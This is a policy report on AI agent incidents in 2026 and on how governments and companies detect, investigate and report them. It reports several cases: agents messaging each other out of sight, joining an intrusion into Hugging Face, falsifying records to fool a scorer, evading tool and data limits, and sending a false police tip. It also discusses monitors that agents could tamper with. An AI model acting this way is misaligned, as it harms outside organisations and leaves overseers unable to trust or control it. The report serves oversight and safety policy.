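Outside evaluators see the logs of the tests they run, and those who work for several developers can recognise a fault that affects more than one of them. Irregular says the security problem behind the Gemini intrusions also led to incidents with other companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests. But an evaluator may be reporting its own mistake, and it has its clients' interests to consider. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the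 AI companies had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards.

Journalists made the Gemini case public, although they discovered none of the five events. Google had known about the case for at least seven weeks when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it and the company confirmed it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping it quiet. Journalists also corrected the impression that OpenAI had caught its agents quickly. According to a Reuters story relayed by Paganini (2026), OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI.

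Members of the public can find traces that agents leave on open websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a report published on 4 September described how agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. None of the five cases came from ordinary users, who mostly see what a chatbot tells them. They can report dangerous advice, but they cannot see an agent working inside a company's tests.

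### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

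They found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but joined because it might help the group.

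About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done, and the true share is probably higher because METR's search missed some falsified entries. The examples METR saw were small trials aimed at the scorer, with no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. But such records could also mislead a monitor that reads them.

The investigators had planned to stay two days. They returned twice because their first datasets had gaps, and they revised their account considerably each time. They ended up with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

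OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why between 7 and 13 July. The investigation did not cover:

- the agents' unsanctioned communication in earlier training, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems
- whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs were adequate

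METR therefore could not establish why OpenAI had taken so long to notice. It also could not run the model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers did not have access to that model either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says it worried that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings. The American aviation board does not face that problem because it can compel evidence.

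According to METR's proposals, as reported by The Decoder, a thorough investigation would need much more access. Investigators would have to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also sees a place for narrower inquiries that give the public the basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI fits that description.

### What companies choose to publish

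OpenAI has also begun publishing cases of what it calls "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. It released six reports in September. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases therefore became public at least two months after they happened.

The series lets outsiders study behaviour they could rarely have observed themselves, including cases with no victim to report them. But OpenAI decides which cases to include, and the cluster in May and June may reflect which runs it searched rather than when its agents behaved worst. Readers also can't tell from a list of cases how many runs went well.

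Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and evading limits on a web-reading tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned which agencies had received the visa applications and the false tip from officials who spoke to journalists.

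A company that publishes more about its incidents can look worse than one that publishes less. Of the 24 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, all drawn from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. As with Libya's missing outbreak bulletins, these counts reflect how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

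### How public databases count incidents

Two public databases are meant to cover AI incidents of every kind, from chatbot advice to car crashes. Volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news reports. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents, supported by 5,300 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other, a monitor that uses AI to summarise and label news stories.

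The OECD and the AI Incident Database count incidents differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats the intrusions at three organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July as one entry. The AI Incident Database gives at least two of them separate numbers, each with 16 reports. But it uses a single number for the actions of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in the British institute's tests.

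Databases that rely on the news also miss events that nobody writes about. If Anthropic had never searched its records, the false murder tip would have stayed in a spam folder and no database would have listed it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a trade-off between news-based databases, which cover many kinds of harm thinly, and specialised sources, which are more representative but do not exist for every harm.

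A rising count can mislead as well, because it combines three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share reported

Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks in one year, one in 10,000 causes harm, and the press reports a tenth of those cases. The database gains 10 incidents. The next year agents carry out four million tasks, one in 20,000 causes harm, and the press reports a fifth of the cases. The database gains 40 incidents. The count has quadrupled even though each task is half as likely to cause harm. Nobody can distinguish this from a real increase in risk per task without a measure of use and a rough estimate of the share of cases reported.

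### Checking a database against compulsory crash reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether such a database can nevertheless show how a risk is developing. Borrowing from epidemiology, they sorted each type of incident into six phases:

1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
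2. *Rare occurrence*: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate settles at a high level.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. *Rare and mitigated*: controls work well, though some risk remains.

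Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the method because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. The AI Incident Database had only 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and it added them an average of 170 days late.

The researchers assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the database and once from the state's collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

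kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from the database about which phase the state's records would show. The database contained no incidents in more than half of the months, while California's records contained collisions throughout. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, which rose only to 0.20 when the researchers shifted one series by two months to allow for late news reports.

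Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since companies must report minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. But the kappa is so close to zero that a small correction is unlikely to make the method reliable. Sean McGregor, who created the AI Incident Database, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come from a rival.

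From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so it does not establish that the cars became safer. However, a flat count does not rule out a falling risk.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using both the database and their knowledge of a technology. They tried this themselves and identified Waymo's arrival in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. That is encouraging, but they were looking back at a well-known history, and experts judging a new kind of AI agent would have less information.

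No authority records how often people use tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, so the researchers counted how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub. Bookmarks show interest in a tool but don't measure how many fakes people made with it, so the paper treats the resulting phases as patterns in reporting rather than measures of risk. Readers may mistake one for the other. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model, the *Guardian* ran a story that called the post a study.

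AI companies could supply better measures of how much their agents are used, since they know how many tasks those agents perform, but they would need to count the right tasks. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts come to about one in 120 million. All four happened in security tests built by the same partner, with an internet connection that was supposed to be closed. The rate among tests with that fault must have been far higher, but Anthropic has not published how many such tests there were.

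## Reporting rules for AI incidents: thresholds, deadlines and gaps

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to disclose the events of 2026. No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). California and the European Union have reporting laws in force, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

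### Who must report, and how fast

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. By January 2026 only xAI and OpenAI had publicly passed that mark, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

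The table compares the three laws. Its sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and, for the European reporting duty, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
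| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
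| Publicity | Confidential; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Confidential; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Confidential |

Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit and uses essentially the same definition of an incident as the other two states, according to Fischer and Presta. The figure for the European fine comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York's legislature cut the state's fines to a tenth of the original amounts before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

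California can fine only large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the law if it fails to report.

Under New York's "reasonable belief" test, the reporting period begins before a company has finished investigating. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face case on 20 July and the Medicare case on 12 August. If both had counted as incidents, New York's law, had it been in force, would have required reports by 23 July and 15 August, and California's would have required them by 4 August and 27 August. The Australian government heard about the Medicare case on 10 September.

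Even a prompt report might not have reached the Australians. California's office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the state's law doesn't mention victims or foreign governments. New York's office can choose to inform "other governmental entities". Neither state requires developers to warn the organisations their agents break into.

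New York borrowed some features of a standing system. Developers will share the cost of running the scheme, and large ones must give the state three points of contact, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as published by Public.Law, also lets the office add reporting requirements by regulation. California's law provides for a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of what counts as an incident.

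### What counts as an incident

California and New York require reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
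- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

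The EU's "serious incident" needs no such number of victims. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

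DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

Three American agencies have written a much broader definition, but into guidance that nobody has to follow. They are NIST, CISA and the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and sets out ten practices in five stages:

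| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

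Some of the agencies' detailed advice would have helped in July. They recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels, allowing network access only to approved addresses, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings.

Under the guidance, a *control incident* happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so breaches its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and nobody outside the company has to suffer harm. The guidance calls an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cyber incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both:

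| Event | Control incident? | Cyber incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Claude sends police a false tip through a public form | Probably | Doubtful |
| A criminal tells an agent to steal files | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking passwords | No | Yes |

A *control near miss* is an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose a company leaves an internet connection open during a hacking test, and the agent happens to stay on its task. The company has learned that its containment failed, without anyone being harmed. None of the state laws requires it to report this, although the clause on deception covers some events that hurt nobody.

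The guidance leaves severity scoring for future work, so two companies could reasonably disagree about which actions are "significant". NIST has also said in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) that it will update its general incident response guide and clarify the duties of developers, deployers and users.

Voluntary federal guidance could still become binding through state law. California and New York may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this route but did not follow the federal document would break state law.

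### Which words decide the Hugging Face case

Applied to the same attack, the definitions give different answers:

| Definition | Did the attack meet it? | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: access to weights | No | Nobody suffered "death or bodily injury" |
| State laws: catastrophic harm | No | Far fewer than 50 casualties and no sign of $1 billion in damage |
| State laws: loss of control | No | Nobody suffered "death or bodily injury" |
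| State laws: deceiving the developer | Arguable | "Against the frontier developer" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| EU: serious incident | Disputed | "Serious harm to property" and the reach of the other categories |
| Federal guidance: control incident | Yes | The agents' actions were significant and "uninstructed" |

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this attack did too little harm for the law to cover it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold.

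The clause on deception could have caused OpenAI the most trouble. The falsified records METR examined were aimed at the test's automatic scorer rather than at people. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is not deceiving the developer, but California could answer that the scorer was one of the developer's controls. The exception for tests would probably not settle this, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills rather than to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

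OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the law required this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the case reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, a question that Euronews raises in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

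The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this from remarks made in Dublin by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had gained its enforcement powers only in August. A request for information is an early step in an inquiry and does not mean that either company has broken the law.

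OpenAI handled another security incident, known as "RubyGems", differently. It sent the AI Office no formal report, although the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. When the threshold is vague, a cautious company may report more than it has to and a bolder one may report nothing, so the number of reports partly depends on the companies' legal advice.

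### The White House's demand and its offer

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. A task force's statement is not a law or regulation, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk losing the government's goodwill and contracts.

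In mid-November the task force turned to an incentive, advising federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents over the next 12 months, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Officials said the agencies' existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. Each agency can decide how far to follow the advice, which does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

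A rough calculation shows why liability matters. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal bills and lost contracts. If the company hides the incident and someone exposes it, it pays the same $10 million plus a $1 million state fine. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 91%. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, and reporting would be cheaper if the chance of exposure were above about 1.6%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company caught hiding an incident also loses trust. Still, the states' fines alone are too small to change many decisions, so a promise that lowers the cost of reporting could do more.

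### A warning channel with China

Governments have no equivalent of the International Health Regulations for AI. On 20 September 2026, just after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

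The next day, Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the US proposal, which left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that both countries planned a channel through which either could quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the planned channel as part of a wider dialogue in which the two governments would also compare how they review advanced models before release.

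Neither Sedensky nor EconoTimes reports a definition of a serious incident, a deadline, or an office on either side that would receive the warnings. The health regulations have all three, and governments still miss the deadlines. The American government could warn others only after learning of an incident itself, and it has no clear legal power to make companies report one. A channel between two countries would not have helped Australia either.

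### Incidents that the criteria miss

Reporting rules miss some harmful events because of how the rules are designed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a 2026 study, proposed eight criteria for deciding when to pass an AI incident to a higher authority and tested them on ten cases. The cases, some real and some constructed, covered cyberattacks, weapons, psychological harm and groups of interacting agents.

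The study found that the criteria depend on three layers: definitions, available data and the rule that triggers a report. A gap in an earlier layer carries into later ones. For instance, if the definition of harm leaves out false messages to public agencies, nobody will count them, and a rule based on the count will never trigger a report.

According to the study, one reason reporting rules miss cases is that they judge every incident separately, which hides harm that accumulates. If an unsupervised agent tricked 30 million people into paying $40 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but California counts only damage "arising from a single incident". The developer could argue that the agent committed 30 million small frauds, each far below the threshold.

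Rules designed for separate events can also miss continuous harm. If a chatbot slightly worsens the mental health of many of its users, there may be no particular day on which an incident occurred, and so nothing to start a 15-day reporting period. The study suggests setting a tolerable level of such harm in advance, an idea borrowed from financial regulation. Crossing that level would trigger action, much as health agencies raise an alarm when cases exceed a baseline.

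Ten cases show that such gaps exist, but are too few to show how often real incidents fall into them. The researchers also tested criteria they had written themselves, so a regulator's rules might have different gaps.

### Should the threshold be lower?

Supporters of a high threshold worry that officials would otherwise receive more minor reports than they could handle. Companies raised the same objection to CISA's draft rule on cyber incidents. A duty to report every transcript that a company's software flags would be useless, since Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four serious incidents.

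But a rule could require some reports without producing 9.2 million. In a week, a small office could read the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. The number of cases would grow with the use of agents, and companies would still have to sort them first, which gives them some control over what officials see. Less serious findings could also go through informal channels. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments.

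Companies also fear that reports would reveal trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. This is a better argument for confidentiality than for a high threshold, and the state laws already exempt incident reports from public-records requests. But confidentiality means the public will see only yearly summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may have little to describe if no incident has met the definition. Removing a company's name may also fail to hide its identity, because so few companies are known to train models above the threshold.

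Self-incrimination is a more serious difficulty, since a report gives regulators and plaintiffs a dated account of what went wrong. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim can still use the facts in court. The danger of criminal charges is smaller in the United States, where the main law against hacking requires proof of intent. Fischer and Presta point out that it's hard to identify anyone responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Lawmakers can address the remaining risk by limiting how others may use a report, as the American aviation programme does for pilots who report near misses. A high threshold also protects companies from lawsuits, but it deprives officials of the early reports they would need to prevent a disaster.

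## Designing an AI incident regime: what carries over and what does not

Reporting laws specify when a company must tell the government about an AI incident. A working regime also needs people to find incidents, verify them, warn the victims and help with the response. Health and computer security agencies have tried most of the possible ways to organize this work, but AI incidents differ from outbreaks and software flaws in ways that affect nearly every design choice.

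### How AI incidents differ

| | Outbreak | Software flaw | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Many clinics and laboratories | Anyone with a copy of the program | Mostly a few developers |
| Interference with monitoring | None from the virus | Possible from an attacker | Possible from the agent itself |
| Usual speed | Days to months | Hours to months | Minutes to days |
| Repair | Isolation, treatment, vaccine | A patch | Retraining or tighter limits, often without a complete cure |
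| Stopping the source | Impossible once a virus is widespread | Owners can disconnect the program | Possible on the developer's computers, impossible for released copies |
| Who wants secrecy | Affected governments | Software makers and victims | Developers that fear rivals, and states that see AI as a military asset |

Some of these differences help. A developer can keep a transcript of everything an agent did, which no epidemiologist has for a virus, and it can shut down every copy of a model on its own computers. It loses both advantages if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy and nobody can recall the copies. For example, no developer would have a transcript of an attack like the one demonstrated at the University of Toronto in June 2026, in which publicly available models powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices (Matias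 and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

A flaw in a model may also have no patch. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that a model's safety failures occur with some probability and are harder to remove than security flaws, which programmers can patch. Suppose an agent ignores a limit once in 1,000 runs, and retraining cuts this to once in 10,000. A developer with five million runs a day would still have to catch 500 failures a day.

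### Finding incidents without the developer's help

During the bird flu outbreak, officials found infected dairy herds by testing pooled milk, without waiting for farmers to report them. An AI regime also needs sources that don't depend on the developer, who may miss an incident or prefer not to report it. Victims can be one such source, as when Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. Security teams could also set up decoy servers and web forms that no honest visitor would use, as they already do to catch people exploiting software flaws.

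Outsiders can rarely tell whose agent they have caught. A positive milk sample can be traced to a farm because the dairy knows whose milk went into the silo. Even OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until a week after the July attack had ended. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent, among other measures. These would work best for agents from cooperative companies, since someone running a private copy of a model could remove any label.

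Ordinary users notice other kinds of harm, such as dangerous advice, but few would think to tell a government. In a European poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the seller or service provider, and only 10% told a public agency. Companies that sell AI services would therefore have to pass serious complaints on to the government. A single place to send them would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of oil spills and train crashes and forwards them to the agencies responsible.

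### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

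Near misses are also much more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI regime that collected only harmful events would probably miss most of the evidence.

Deciding what counts as a near miss is harder. Under the American guidance of October 2026, that depends on whether an event carried a foreseeable or imminent risk, which is open to dispute. Nuclear regulators have a clearer test. In 2024 the operator of a plant in Connecticut notified its regulator because a barrier meant to hold back radiation after a meltdown had been out of order for eight hours. Ortega (2025) points out in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that nothing suggested a meltdown was coming.

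The operator only had to establish that the safeguard was broken, without judging how close the plant had come to disaster. An AI rule could likewise require a report whenever a monitor or a network barrier had failed for longer than a set time. Such a rule would have applied to the open internet connections in the tests of Gemini and Claude even if no agent had used them.

### Aviation's confidential reports

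The TWA crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to invite reports of mistakes and hazards. But the FAA can also suspend a pilot's licence. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

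1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. They may telephone the reporter for more detail.
3. If the report describes a hazard that someone could remove, such as a confusing sign on a taxiway, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever is responsible for it.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
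5. The most useful reports enter a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA promises not to seek the reporter's identity or use the report to punish anyone. It may still learn of a broken rule from another source, such as radar. In that case it can record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

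- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no such protection. NASA passes them to investigators with the names attached.

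By its fiftieth anniversary, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA doesn't check whether reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it cannot order anyone to remove a hazard. It also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The design of the aviation scheme would be easier to copy than the trust behind it. American railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. AI developers might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and guard details of their models. The FAA also runs some of its other reporting programmes with trade unions, which are rare in AI companies. A pilot mainly fears the regulator, whereas an engineer who reports a near miss at an AI company may fear the employer more.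 A government promise not to impose fines would not protect that engineer's job, so the scheme would also need to protect people who file reports from dismissal.

A company could receive similar protection through a *safe harbour*, a promise of leniency for those who meet set conditions. Aviation's 10-day limit would make it demanding. OpenAI would not have qualified, because it took at least 29 days to tell the Australians about the Medicare intrusion. Fischer and Presta report that it has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by its cases 7 to 17 days after finding them, so it would have qualified only where the delay was 10 days or less. The exact delays are not public.

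A safe harbour from regulators would not stop private plaintiffs from using a candid report, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A reasonable compromise would be to divide incidents as aviation does, giving near misses confidentiality and leniency and sending events that harmed outsiders to investigators.

### Demanding evidence and setting alarm levels

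Investigators need legal powers like those of the American aviation board, because the company under investigation holds the best evidence. METR had no such powers at OpenAI. State reporting laws do not supply that evidence either, since they require little more than the date and a short summary, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The paper calls for giving officials rule-making and investigative powers, so that they can find out how hard it was for the agents to escape and whether the company had missed earlier signs.

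After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States stationed at least two government inspectors at every nuclear plant. An AI agency could afford to do the same at the leading AI developers because there are few of them, and a resident inspector could notice a broken monitor that nobody had reported. Inspectors who share an office with a company for years may become too sympathetic to it, so the agency would need to rotate them.

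*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) suggests a flight recorder for AI, which would save technical data and details of the system's surroundings during an incident. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may tamper with its logs, and METR found falsified records in the Hugging Face transcripts. The recorder would therefore be useful only if it wrote to a place the agent could not reach. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise companies to test and secure their monitors, and to keep evidence.

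Graded alarms are easier to justify for AI than for disease, where an affected country may face travel bans at any level. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is. An AI scale could follow the same principle:

| Level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A monitor failed but no agent misbehaved | Include it in a regular report |
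| Middle | An agent entered another organisation's system | Warn the victim and notify the agency within 24 hours |
| High | Agents are still attacking or copying themselves | Stop them automatically, then notify |

Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports for many events because these cost less and let engineers deal with the problem first. The top level cannot wait for a committee discussion, as a PHEIC usually does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took two or three actions a minute on average, so an official who called back after an hour would have missed about 150 actions. The software must already contain the rule for when to stop, with people reviewing each stop afterwards. False alarms would interrupt customers' work, as they do when security software disconnects a healthy server.

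### Names, leadership, experts and money

Before CVE, security tools used different names for the same software flaw. AI companies have a similar problem when several have the same failure but describe it differently. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, starting with common categories. Finland and Norway said experts would discuss it, but nobody set a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

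A CVE number refers to a flaw in particular versions of a program, and each version either has the flaw or does not. The equivalent for a model would be a tendency that varies with the task and may return after retraining. An AI incident regime could sensibly number containment faults separately from behavioural ones. An open internet connection in a test is a containment fault that is either fixed or not, so it fits the CVE pattern well. The entry for a behaviour, such as fooling a scorer, should record how often it happens in a standard test before and after each attempted repair.

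Companies may prefer to share such details only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Public numbers need not reveal trade secrets, because an entry could name the kind of failure and leave out the method that produced it, just as security teams delay publishing the details of a flaw.

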